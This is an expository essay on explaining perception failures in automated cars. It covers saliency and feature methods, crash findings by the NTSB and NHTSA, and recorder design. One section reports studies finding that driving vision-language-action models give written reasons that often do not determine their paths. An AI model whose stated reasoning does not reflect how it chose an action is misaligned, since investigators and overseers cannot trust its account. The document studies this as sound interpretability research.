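Every heat map has a hottest area, so it can look like an explanation even when it isn't one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and made the maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot explain the trained network.

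Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, failed it. Its maps barely changed, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible long after the attribution values had become meaningless. A clear outline of a truck on a heat map may therefore reflect only the edges in the input image.

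*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on three detectors and found that the outcome depended more on the detector than on the method. All four methods did well on EfficientDet-D0. Guided backpropagation did well there partly because that detector lacks the type of unit at which the method discards values, so it reduces to plain gradients. On Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern even with all the weights randomised. The study used only 15 images and scored the maps largely by eye, but the result suggests that an investigator should run the test on the same network that missed the truck, which takes little effort once she has the weights.

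Passing that test shows that a map depends on the weights, but not that the highlighted parts mattered to the detection. Researchers check the second point with deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test removes pixels, starting with those most important according to the map, and tracks how fast the detection disappears. An insertion test adds pixels to an empty image in the same order and tracks how fast the detection appears. On objects that YOLOv3 had detected, D-RISE did clearly better than plain gradients on insertion (0.56 against 0.46, higher is better) but only slightly better on deletion (0.044 against 0.046, lower is better). For a missed truck, a deletion test can measure little because the detection score is low from the start.

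Both tests also change the image in ways that can mislead. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews two known problems with deletion. An image with holes differs from anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is unfamiliar. The shape of the holes can also reveal the class of the object that was there.

*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) applied D-RISE to one pedestrian detector on two collections of driving video. The deletion results depended on how strongly the detector had responded to the pedestrian, and they differed between the collections even when that strength was the same. A good average result on one set of roads is therefore poor evidence that a map of one truck on another road is correct.

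In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) used artificial data instead of photographs. The data followed logical rules, so they knew what information each answer required. Every method they analysed missed some of that information in some scenarios. Part of the difficulty is that when either of two clues would have been enough for a detection, a saliency map could fairly give each clue all of the credit, half of it or none.

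### Features inside the network

Heat maps show which part of an image the score came from, but not what the network detected there. To find that out, an analyst has to interpret the activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute. Individual units are usually thought to be hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated patterns. In late 2026, some researchers claimed that individual units are mostly understandable, but their claims were about language models, not vision or driving networks.

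A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) gives the usual form. Leaving out constant offsets, it turns a layer's activations *h* into features *z* and then rebuilds the activations as *ĥ*:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h*),  *ĥ* = *W*_d *z*

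ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses the two sets of weights, *W*ₑ and *W*_d, to minimise

*L* = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₁

The first term makes the copy accurate, and the second penalises active features so that most stay at zero. The analyst then collects the images that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "vehicle ahead". The name is a guess until she turns the feature up or down and observes the effect. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a coherent set of example images may not show that a feature influences behaviour.

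Examining the network's internal features can help identify which stage lost the object, even in an end-to-end network that has no object list. If the "vehicle ahead" features are strongly active in the crash images but the planned path runs into the truck, the fault is probably in a later stage. If those features are inactive, either the fault is in an earlier stage or the network represents trucks in some other way.

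In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) inserted sparse autoencoders into two end-to-end driving models that score many possible paths and choose the best. They found several features for a vehicle ahead, which differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. In one model, these features also affected the score for obeying traffic lights, presumably because a car close in front often means a junction. An investigator would want to know about this shortcut because it could fail on a road where that pattern doesn't hold.

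Motzkus and Bernhard also switched off three features that seemed to do harm. The model's overall driving score rose from 0.50 to 0.59, with fewer collisions but less progress along the route. This is good evidence that the features influence the driving. But they had picked the features for their effect on the scores, not for any meaning they had found in them, so the experiment improved the driving without explaining why the model had driven badly. Inserting the autoencoder had also lowered the score from 0.52 to 0.50, so the network they analyzed was not quite the original one.

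The same models show the problem of absent evidence. One part of the model gives a path the maximum score for traffic lights when the scene contains none. As Motzkus and Bernhard point out, this high score reflects a lack of evidence for a violation, which attribution methods handle badly because they work best on strong signals. A path that ends in an undetected truck could get a high "no collision" score in the same way.

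A second study, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026), compared features with behaviour more systematically. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a single-camera driving model. When they edited a green traffic light to red, a few features changed sharply and the planned path changed from driving on to stopping. They then amplified the features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, one at a time, to see whether the model braked more. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.17, so each accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other.

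The model that Gagvani and colleagues studied also depended heavily on inputs other than the image. When they combined images with different route instructions and recent movements of the car, only about a third of the variation in the features involved the image. A feature that seems to represent an obstacle may therefore partly reflect the car's speed. To use a feature's name in a finding about one crash, investigators would need to support it with tests on that crash's images.

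### Tracing a miss to training images

The methods so far leave open why training produced the weakness. The rule by which training updates the weights suggests a way to investigate that. A training step on image *i* changes the weights by −*η**g*ᵢ, where *g*ᵢ is the gradient of the error on that image. If *g*_c is the gradient of the error on the crash image, with the truck correctly marked, the step changes the crash error by approximately

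Δ*L*_c ≈ −*η* (*g*ᵢ · *g*_c)

A positive product means that the step on image *i* made the truck easier to detect, and a negative one means that the step made it harder. The sum of the products over all the steps that used image *i* estimates the image's influence. The images with the most negative totals might include pale billboards that people had correctly left unmarked, or trucks that they had forgotten to mark, and the two cases would need different repairs.

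Influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to this problem in 2017, instead use the finished weights to estimate how the result would have changed if training had left an image out. The mathematics assumes that training has settled at a point of lowest error, which large networks seldom reach exactly. A firmer test is to retrain the network several times, to allow for chance, without the suspected images and see whether it now detects the truck. Feldman and colleagues did something similar, but they added artificial emergency lights to training pictures rather than removing images.

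Like the heat maps, this method works poorly for absences. If the network missed the trailer because the training collection had none like it, no training image caused the miss. The best evidence would then come from searching the collection thoroughly, finding hardly any similar trailers, and retraining the network with some added. All of this requires the manufacturer's training data.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

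Some end-to-end models, called vision-language-action models, generate a written reason before they produce a path, for example "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." If a car using such a model hit a truck after generating the words "the road ahead is clear", those words could be the explanation that every other method struggles to provide, but only if they had helped to determine the path.

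Plausibility is a poor test of whether an explanation is correct. *VISLIX* (2025), a tool for examining errors in vision models, includes machine-written explanations of those errors. For one missed dog, the explanation lists an obstructing wooden object, a partly visible body, dark lighting and a close-up view. Any of these might be right, but the tool's makers marked some of the other explanations as incorrect.

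Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the link directly in four models. They kept the camera images fixed, edited the text that the model had generated and measured how far the path moved. Even a harmless rewording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

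Δ = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

*D* is the average distance between matching points on two paths. The percentages in the table express each result as a share of the effect of blanking out the cameras. The last column counts the cases where the path ended on the side named in the text. The researchers tested ORION on a different set of scenes from the other three.

| Model | Removing the text | Changing its meaning (largest effect) | Path agrees with the stated side |
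|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | 4% | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually names the side the car goes to, but changing the text's meaning affects the path less than removing the text does. The most likely explanation is that the text and the path both follow from the images, so the text can describe the path accurately without causing it.

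In Alpamayo-1.5, altering the written reason moves the path by about 0.6 m on average. But removing the text changes the path no more than paraphrasing it does, so the model evidently can produce its usual path without the written reason. The side named in the text also matches the side the path takes no more often than chance. Manalu and colleagues determined the side from where the path ended, so a small nudge on a curving road could be assigned to the wrong side. But curves should affect the "left" and "right" groups about equally, and the typical end points of the two groups were only 1 cm apart.

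The comparison with blank cameras may understate the text's importance, since hardly any change of wording could affect a car as much as losing its camera images. Even so, these results give an investigator little basis for accepting a written reason as the cause of a car's path without testing it.

In a more encouraging experiment, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to remove an object cited in the text, such as a stopped truck, and reran three of the models. The new text no longer mentioned the object, though the path did not always match the new text. So the text does depend on the images. But an investigator studying a missed truck would need to know that the text reliably mentions a truck when there is one, and removing objects doesn't test this.

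In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves the driving from reasoning that reflects how the model chose its action. For 200 samples, they had an annotator compare the text Alpamayo produced before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often planned better paths even where its text was no better or had become worse.

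Foutter and colleagues then trained a model with an additional reward for text that fits the scene, is coherent from step to step and matches the path. By their measure, this improved faithfulness by 4% over one standard training method and 18% over another, and it made the model respond more strongly to rare, edited scenes. The measure scores consistency, which they acknowledge isn't enough, because a model can produce perfectly consistent text and still compute its path in a way the text doesn't describe.

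An investigator with the weights could test the sentence from the crash by keeping the images the same, replacing "the road ahead is clear" with "a truck is blocking the lane" and letting the model plan again. If the model now plans to brake, the faulty text probably contributed to the crash. If the planned path doesn't change, she has to look for the cause elsewhere in the network.

### Is there a short reason to find?

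Some researchers think neural networks are opaque only because adequate tools for studying them do not exist yet. Networks are unusually well suited to study, since an analyst can record every activation, change any one of them and repeat the experiment exactly. The tools have also improved. Visual Precision Search succeeded on one and a half times as many missed objects as D-RISE, and researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find features that change how a model drives. Designers could help by building networks that are easier to explain. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that driving models should score violations instead of compliance, so that a strong signal corresponds to something present in the scene.

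The opposing view is that a miss may have no short reason, however good the tools become. The investigator in this section already has every weight, but millions of weights act together, and the result may depend on too many small contributions for any sentence to summarise fairly. Motzkus and Bernhard's work on driving models gives this view some support. They found several partly redundant features for a car ahead, which different parts of the model used in different combinations, and they consider a complete dictionary of named features generally infeasible. They call fully understanding such features and their interactions a largely open research problem, which is compatible with either view.

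Much of the disagreement depends on how concentrated the causes of a miss are, which an investigator can measure. Suppose the truck's score was 0.08 below the threshold. If three features account for 0.07 of the shortfall, better tools should find them, and the report can name them. If 800 features account for 0.0001 each, the correct explanation is a list of all those small effects, and better tools would only confirm it. To find out which is true, the investigator could take an edited image in which the network does detect the truck, copy that image's features into the crash run one at a time, starting with the most influential, and count how many it takes to cross the threshold. Because features interact, the count could depend on the order, so she would have to try several orders. The result may well differ from one miss to another.

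Researchers can also find a short reason without looking inside the network. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) describe a program that learns if-then rules linking a detector's errors to outside conditions, such as the weather, road type, time of day and image contrast. One rule might be that the detector is unreliable at night when contrast is low. Such rules are easy to read, and the program can update them when the manufacturer retrains the network.

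A rule that the network is more likely to miss low-contrast trucks at night makes no claim about the weights, so someone who thinks the weights will never yield a short reason can still accept it. An engineer could use the rule to decide which images to collect. But the network also detects many low-contrast trucks at night, and the rule cannot explain why it missed this one.

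## Wording a finding of cause when the network is unexplained

An investigator who cannot explain the network still has to finish the report. The NTSB could not say exactly what the perception software had done at Williston, Culver City, San Antonio or Philadelphia, but it published a probable cause for each crash. A probable cause is the agency's formal statement of what caused a crash, meant to help prevent similar ones. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

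### Four probable causes

All four statements, condensed in the table, begin with a driver's failure. The Culver City statement comes from the NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*.

| Crash | Main cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | The truck driver did not yield, and the car driver was inattentive because he relied too much on the automation | The design of Autopilot, which let him stop attending to the road for long periods and ignore Tesla's guidance |
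| Culver City | The driver was inattentive and relied too much on the automation, Autopilot's design let him disengage, and he ignored Tesla's guidance | None listed separately |
| San Antonio | The driver was distracted, probably by the navigation display, and relied too much on the automation | The "inability" of the Ford's system to detect and respond to the stopped Honda; the Honda's position in the lane, possibly because its driver was drunk |
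| Philadelphia | The driver was drunk and distracted, probably by a phone, and relied too much on the automation | Driving about 27 mph over the limit; Ford's poor integration of its speed-management system with BlueCruise |

Only the San Antonio probable-cause statement mentions perception, even though that car's BlueCruise module had stored nothing about the crash and nobody could check whether the system had detected the Honda. The Philadelphia module recorded a late detection with zero confidence, but the probable-cause statement for that crash does not mention detection.

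The NTSB does not explain the difference, but speed may be the reason. The Philadelphia Ford was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, and the NTSB concluded that its warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help at the speed limit. The San Antonio Ford was less than 5 mph over its limit, so speed could explain less of that crash.

"Inability" is a strong word for the San Antonio evidence, because a single failure to brake for the Honda does not show that the system could not have braked. Elsewhere in the same report, the NTSB says more cautiously that both crashes were "likely" outside the capabilities of the cars' collision-avoidance systems.

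### What "not designed to" can establish

The Williston report separately concludes that the software "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck crossing the car's path". The claim that it did not identify the truck depends on the missing log entry. The claim about its design applies to every car of that type, and the evidence for it comes from outside the crash.

Much of that evidence appears in NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the regulator's investigation. Shortly after the crash, NHTSA tested a 2015 Tesla Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. Both cars avoided a collision in most tests behind a vehicle that was stopped, moving slowly or braking. Neither responded effectively when a realistic artificial vehicle crossed the car's path at a right angle or turned left across it.

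The first set of tests is a control, showing that the sensors and brakes worked, so a broken part is a poor explanation for the failures in the second set. The Mercedes results suggest that the limitation was not peculiar to Tesla. Repeating the tests strengthens this evidence, all of which can be gathered without a crash log. If a car has a chance *p* of braking in each run, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Twenty failures in 20 runs, for example, would make any *p* above about 14% implausible at the usual 95% level.

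NHTSA also gives a reason for the limitation that comes close to explaining the vision software. The Tesla's camera system classified objects using a large collection of images of the rear ends of vehicles, in which the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. This helps explain why training or design left a weakness, and NHTSA could give this explanation without interpreting any weights.

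However, the tests cannot show what happened at Williston. They measured whether the cars responded, not whether the software detected the target, and the target was an artificial vehicle instead of a 72-foot truck. Their results would also be the same whether or not the crashed car had an additional fault, such as a dirty lens. Even a well-supported reason for the general limitation may not fit a particular crash. In crossing tests that NHTSA sponsored before 2011, systems usually recognised the target very late or not at all, partly because it was in view only briefly. That reason may not apply at Williston, where NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds.

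According to the NTSB's report, when the Tesla's cruise control was on, as it was at Williston, the car could also brake for an object in its path that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided that the radar detected it too. The car therefore had a way to brake for a trailer that its camera software had never learned to recognise. The design-level answer, "not designed to identify crossing trucks", does not explain why this second way of braking also failed.

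The design-level answer weakens Tesla's explanation that the camera failed to distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky. Popular Science's *Tesla’s fatal crash can’t be blamed on software errors* suggested the reason might be simpler, since Tesla had built the system to prevent rear-end collisions. If so, the car would have hit a dark trailer too. The trailer's colour might still explain why the camera missed it, but not why the car failed to brake.

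For the two Fords, the NTSB could rely only on the standard test protocols. The US government's programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested emergency braking for a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and the European programme tested it at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three. The crashes happened at 72 and 75 mph, and because no programme tested the system at those speeds, the results don't show that it would fail there. According to Ford's manual, the system could detect stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed. "Likely outside the capabilities" is therefore a weaker finding than the one about crossing vehicles in 2016.

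### Does a remedy need the mechanism?

One side of this dispute holds that a system-level cause is enough because it leads to the useful remedies. NHTSA's later investigation of Autopilot is a good example. The agency reviewed 956 reported crashes and found 211 in which the front of a Tesla had hit a vehicle, person or object in its path (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). For 109 of these, it could measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. It could establish the driver's response in 135 incidents, and in 82% of them the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

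NHTSA found a safety defect in how weakly Autopilot kept drivers engaged. The perception software may have failed for a different reason in each crash, but the agency didn't have to determine those reasons, because an attentive driver could have avoided many of the collisions and made others less severe. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023.

The NTSB's recommendations after the BlueCruise crashes also work without an explanation of the network. The agency asked Ford for driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances away from the road, and for emergency braking that drivers cannot switch off while using BlueCruise. A performance standard doesn't require an explanation either. Under a US rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029, emergency braking must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, however the manufacturer achieves this.

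Critics of this approach can point out that better driver monitoring leaves the software just as likely to miss the next truck. In July 2023, seven years after the Williston crash, a Tesla Model Y crashed fatally into the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA says that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash, but does not say why the car failed to stop. By then Tesla had begun replacing its cameras and radar with cameras alone. A finding about driver attention cannot establish whether the two crashes, which look alike, had the same cause in the software.

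The 2023 recall is a useful test of both positions. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars as remedied, or almost 99%, but that figure doesn't measure whether the remedy worked. NHTSA opened an inquiry into that question in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), citing 20 crashes after the remedy and concerns from its own preliminary tests. Part of the remedy also required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024), NHTSA found that the update made no difference to when driver warnings began if a camera, presumably the one facing the driver, was obscured.

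This supports the first side, because NHTSA found good reasons to doubt the remedy by testing cars, without looking inside a network. The 20 crashes alone are weaker evidence. They happened in the four and a half months after Tesla filed the recall, a rate of fewer than five a month. In roughly the year to August 2023, the agency had counted 216 crashes, or about 17 or 18 a month, in what appear to be the same three categories: collisions with something ahead, loss of grip and accidental override of the steering. The remedy may have helped, or the agency may not yet know about many crashes. NHTSA says that gaps in Tesla's data leave the true crash rate uncertain.

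But the recall dealt with warnings and controls, not obstacle detection. Tesla's update for poor visibility is a harder test. Full Self-Driving includes software that should detect when glare or airborne matter such as dust has degraded the cameras' view, and then warn the driver. Tesla began developing an update to this software in June 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, according to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of nine crashes if the cars had had it.

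Even at face value, this is modest support for the update. "Affected" need not mean "prevented", and nine is a small number of crashes. If they were a random sample of such crashes, the share that the update could affect might be from about 7% to 70%. NHTSA also learned of other crashes in similar conditions, in which the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage.

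The lack of a mechanism is a practical problem because the right fix depends on what failed. If glare erased the vehicle ahead from the images, retraining the network could not recover it, and the car would need an earlier warning or another sensor. If the network scored the vehicle too low or the tracker dropped it, the software would need to change. Road tests could show whether the updated car does better in glare, but engineers who don't know which of these faults occurred may test the wrong conditions.

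NHTSA's investigation of Summon, a Tesla feature that moves a parked car without anyone driving it, explained enough to give Tesla a specific fault to repair and test. Investigators knew what had triggered the failure and which function had failed. Electrek reports that snow blocked the cameras in at least two crashes and that the software failed to detect the blockage. Tesla issued six updates during the investigation, including some to improve the detection of blocked cameras.

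A finding about the driver cannot show whether a perception fix works, as critics point out. But to choose a fix, an engineer mainly needs to know which stage failed and what triggered the failure, and then needs tests on many different scenes. Replay can supply much of the information about the stage and the trigger. Explaining the network's individual weights would seldom change the engineer's decision.

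Those tests also have to count false alarms. NHTSA separately investigated complaints that Teslas braked suddenly at higher speeds with no obstacle ahead, and closed the case partly because it found little danger to drivers. A lower confidence threshold could make such braking more common.

### What "no defect" means for a learned component

After the NTSB's hearing on the BlueCruise crashes, Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. In its list of excluded factors, the NTSB makes a narrower claim, that examination of the cars after the crashes revealed "no preexisting mechanical defects". In the same report, the NTSB criticises how Ford implemented BlueCruise, including the lack of any requirement to keep emergency braking switched on.

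The San Antonio evidence also limits what Ford's statement can mean. Investigators had no data from that car's BlueCruise module, including readings of the forward camera's condition that might have revealed an equipment fault. The car was still following its lane, so the camera probably hadn't failed completely, but it could have had a partial fault.

An investigator can compare a brake hose from a crashed car with the manufacturer's drawing. An investigator can also compare a neural network's weights with those in other cars, because every car running the same software version should have the same weights. A match rules out corruption in the crashed car's copy, but it doesn't show that missing the Elantra was correct behavior, because the weights don't specify which cars the network should detect.

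"The network performed as designed" cannot be tested if the design is just the network's weights. It becomes testable if the manufacturer has written a requirement, such as detecting a stopped car at night from 80 m away in at least 99 of 100 runs. A network can meet that requirement and still miss the car in one run in 100. Investigators would then have to ask whether the requirement was strict enough.

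NHTSA's findings on Autopilot changed with the standard it applied. In 2017 it identified no defects in the design or performance of the 2014 to 2016 Model S and Model X, and no incidents in which the systems had not performed as designed. It added that closing the investigation was not a finding that no safety-related defect existed. The 2023 recall covered every Tesla with Autopilot, including those models. The software had changed in the meantime, but NHTSA was also applying a different standard. When it closed the later investigation, it cited a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. A system can perform as its engineers intended and still have a defect of this kind, so a report that finds "no defect" should state which standard it used.

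### Wordings and the evidence for them

The following wordings run from the easiest to support to the hardest. The last column applies them to the four NTSB crashes.

| Wording | Evidence it needs | Crashes that support it |
|---|---|---|
| "No detection was recorded." | A readable log and a list of what it could store | Williston |
| "The system did not request emergency braking." | A working record of braking requests | San Antonio and Philadelphia |
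| "Systems of this type do not respond reliably to crossing vehicles." | Repeated track tests or a clear specification, but no crash log | Williston, as background |
| "The system did not detect the truck." | The full list of objects and tracks, or proof that the log would have captured any detection | None |
| "The detector scored the truck below its threshold." | The image, the candidate boxes and their scores | None |
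| "The network misses the truck in these images." | A replay that first reproduces the log | None |
| "The network missed the truck because of X." | Replays in which changing X alone restores the detection, with control edits and tests of other likely causes | None |

The third wording describes a type of system, so adding it to the first does not justify the fourth. Such systems seldom respond to crossing vehicles, which makes it more likely that this one missed the truck, but the report should present that as an inference. For Williston, a defensible finding would be: "The log contains no detection of the truck, and the car did not warn or brake. Cars of this type did not respond reliably to crossing vehicles in tests. Whether the camera software detected the trailer is unknown."

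The Philadelphia record supports a more specific finding: "The system reported a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence for emergency braking. The camera had flagged no threat, for unknown reasons." The finding could then add that, according to the NTSB, the late detection most likely came from the radar.

In the last wording, X might be low contrast or flashing lights. To name a gap in the training images instead, an investigator also needs the manufacturer's data and a retrained network that no longer misses the truck. To call X a cause of the crash, and not only of the missed detection, she must also show that the car would have braked if the network had detected the truck. The track tests suggest that the Williston Tesla might not have.

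## Deciding what a recorder should keep

The more specific findings need data that none of the cars in the four NTSB crashes saved. A manufacturer could design a recorder that saves such data, but would have to choose which data to keep and what event should make the car save them.

### What each item would explain

Camera frames are the main evidence of what in the scene caused a miss, but on their own they don't show what the software did with the object.

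The list of reported objects shows what the system output. If each entry includes a track number and a predicted path, the list can also reveal a failure that came after detection, as the Tempe record did. Candidates below the confidence threshold show whether the detector drew a box on the object at all, which the Philadelphia log did not show.

Fusion decisions show whether the system discounted one sensor's evidence when combining it with the others'. A recorder could add a reason code like the one missing at Key Largo. The code is a number that identifies the rule the software applied, and it takes only a byte or two.

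Internal activations matter most in an end-to-end network, which may have no objects or candidates to record. Investigators also need the software version and weights to run a replay or to try to trace the miss to the manufacturer's training images, though the version and weights don't explain the miss by themselves.

### The size of a 30-second record

The storage depends on the car, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose a car has eight cameras of 1280 by 960 pixels, and each takes 36 frames a second at 12 bits, or 1.5 bytes, a pixel. The raw frames for 30 seconds take

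8 × 1280 × 960 × 1.5 × 36 × 30 ≈ 15.9 billion bytes,

or about 16 GB. The table gives the other items on similar assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Size for 30 s | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw camera frames | 12 bits a pixel | 16 GB | What in the scene caused the miss; with the software, also which stage lost the object |
| Compressed video | 5 Mbit/s per camera | 150 MB | What was in view and, roughly, what caused the miss |
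| Reported objects and tracks | 200 objects of 100 bytes, 36 times a second | 22 MB | What the system put out, and whether the failure came after detection |
| Candidates below the threshold | 1,000 per camera frame, 28 bytes each | 240 MB | Whether the detector drew no box or scored it too low |
| Fusion decisions | 8 bytes for each reported object | 2 MB | Whether the sensors disagreed, and which rule decided |
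| Activations of one layer | 256 channels of 160 by 120 values, 2 bytes each, per camera frame | 85 GB | Whether the network had features for the object |
| Software version and settings | A short fingerprint and a settings file | Under 1 MB | Which software to use in a replay |

Each candidate's 28 bytes hold four box edges and ten class scores at 2 bytes each. The limit of 1,000 candidates matters more. RetinaNet produces 163,206 candidates for an image a quarter of this size, and storing that many for every frame would take 39 GB, more than the raw images. But if the recorder keeps only the 1,000 highest-scoring candidates, it may discard a very low-scoring box on a truck. An investigator could not then tell whether the detector never drew the box or the recorder discarded it, a gap much like the one in the Williston log. A better rule would also keep every candidate in the car's path,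 whatever its score.

The objects, candidates, fusion decisions and compressed video together come to about 414 MB. With these data from the Philadelphia crash, an investigator could probably have identified the stage at which the system lost the Elantra. They would allow only a rough replay, though, because the video is compressed to about a hundredth of the size of the raw frames.

### Saving the inputs instead of the activations

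The 85 GB covers the activations of a single layer, and a modern network has dozens of layers. An investigator with the exact frames and software can recompute the activations of every layer, so 16 GB of frames usually yields far more than 85 GB of activations.

Keeping the weights adds little to the car's storage, because the manufacturer can hold one copy of each version for all the cars that ran it. A network with 100 million weights at 2 bytes each takes 200 MB. The car stores only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the software that changes if anyone alters a single weight. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) calls for a broader "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the version, configuration and surrounding data that produced it. Without that link, an outside investigator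 has to assume that the model under examination is the one that caused the harm.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also rank the evidence in an AI system by how quickly it disappears. Activations disappear first, because the chip may overwrite them within a single request, and recovering them usually requires tools installed before the incident. Weights and training data last much longer, but an investigator often can't get them from the developer. This ranking is a reason to save the frames, which also vanish at once and which nobody can recompute.

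There are at least four situations in which frames and software are not enough.

The first is when the recorder has compressed the frames. For *The Smart Black Box* (2019), Yao and Atkins ran a public detector on driving-simulator images before and after JPEG compression and scored how well the two sets of detections matched, with 1 as a perfect match. For ordinary driving, the score was 0.68 at half the maximum image quality and 0.32 at a tenth of it, although a person can still recognise the objects in such images. Video compression works differently from JPEG, so these numbers don't transfer directly to the 5 Mbit/s video, but they show why a clip that looks fine to a jury may be a poor input for a replay.

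Saving internal values is clearly worthwhile when a network has a memory. If its output depends on the previous 30 seconds, a 30-second recording can properly reproduce only the last moment. To reproduce all 30 seconds, the recorder could keep a full minute of frames, which takes 32 GB, or save the network's memory once, at the start of the 30-second recording. If that memory is as large as the layer in the table, one copy for all eight cameras adds 79 MB.

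The car's chip may also have been faulty. A healthy computer would then detect the truck on replay, and the investigator might wrongly blame the recording. Saving a total of 1,000 activation values from several layers for each camera frame would take only 17 MB and could show where the replay began to differ from the car's original computation.

Finally, the manufacturer may have gone out of business or may refuse to run the old software. The stored objects and candidates are then the only evidence of what the network did, so they are worth keeping even though a good replay would make most of them redundant.

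### What makes the recorder save

At 16 GB for every 30 seconds, raw frames would fill 1.9 TB an hour. The car therefore needs both a continuous buffer, which overwrites its oldest data, and a trigger, which is an event that makes the car save the buffer permanently.

Airbag deployment is an obvious but unreliable trigger for saving a recording. At Williston, the airbags deployed 8.4 seconds after the car hit the trailer, most likely because the car lost little speed in that first impact, according to the NTSB. A recorder that saved only the five seconds before deployment would have started 3.4 seconds after the collision and would not have shown the truck. To also cover the 10.4-second approach from the crest of the road, it would have needed to save almost 19 seconds.

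The Williston log did not have this problem because it had no trigger. The car wrote its parameter data to a memory card whenever it was on, and the card typically held everything the car had stored in its lifetime. That works for speeds and pedal positions, but raw video would fill such a card within minutes or hours.

Permanent storage wears out if the car rewrites it constantly at 530 MB a second, so a designer would probably hold the buffer's raw frames in working memory. That memory loses its contents when the power fails, and Ford suggested that the power had failed in San Antonio. A backup power supply could last long enough to copy the frames to permanent storage. Alternatively, the car could write the 414 MB of smaller items to permanent storage all the time, at about 14 MB a second, so that a loss of power would destroy only the raw frames.

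Impact triggers also fail to record near misses, such as when a driver steers around a truck that the system has not detected. Near misses could reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. But the system can't start a recording in response to a truck it hasn't detected, so something else has to trigger it.

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Impact or airbag | Most serious crashes | Near misses, and impacts that barely slow the car |
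| Driver brakes or swerves and the system does not | Missed objects that the driver notices | Drivers who aren't watching |
| Sensors disagree | Objects that only one sensor detects | Objects that every sensor misses |
| Anomaly monitor | Scenes unlike the training data | Familiar objects missed in ordinary scenes |

The driver's own reaction is probably the easiest of these signals to collect, and companies that test automated cars already use a version of it. *Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues for sharing such companies' data with the public, describes how these cars record each time the safety driver takes over. Safety drivers also log errors that don't immediately affect the driving, such as when the car reports an object that they can see isn't there. Ordinary owners wouldn't keep such notes, but a car can detect hard braking or a swerve by itself. This trigger would have failed in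 the crashes at Williston and San Antonio because the drivers did not react in time, although in San Antonio the impact itself could have triggered the recording.

Triggering a recording when sensors disagree is mainly useful in near misses, where no impact would trigger one. In Philadelphia it would have added little. The late detection, probably by radar alone, could have made a recorder with a 30-second buffer save the whole approach, but the impact would have triggered the same recording less than half a second later. A car that has only cameras can't use disagreement between camera and radar as a trigger.

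False alarms increase the storage that any such trigger needs. If radar echoes from signs and bridges caused one needless recording an hour, a car driven for an hour a day would collect about 480 GB of raw frames a month. The designer could set the recorder to ignore disagreements outside the car's path, or to save only the smaller items unless a crash follows.

### A prototype that records unfamiliar scenes

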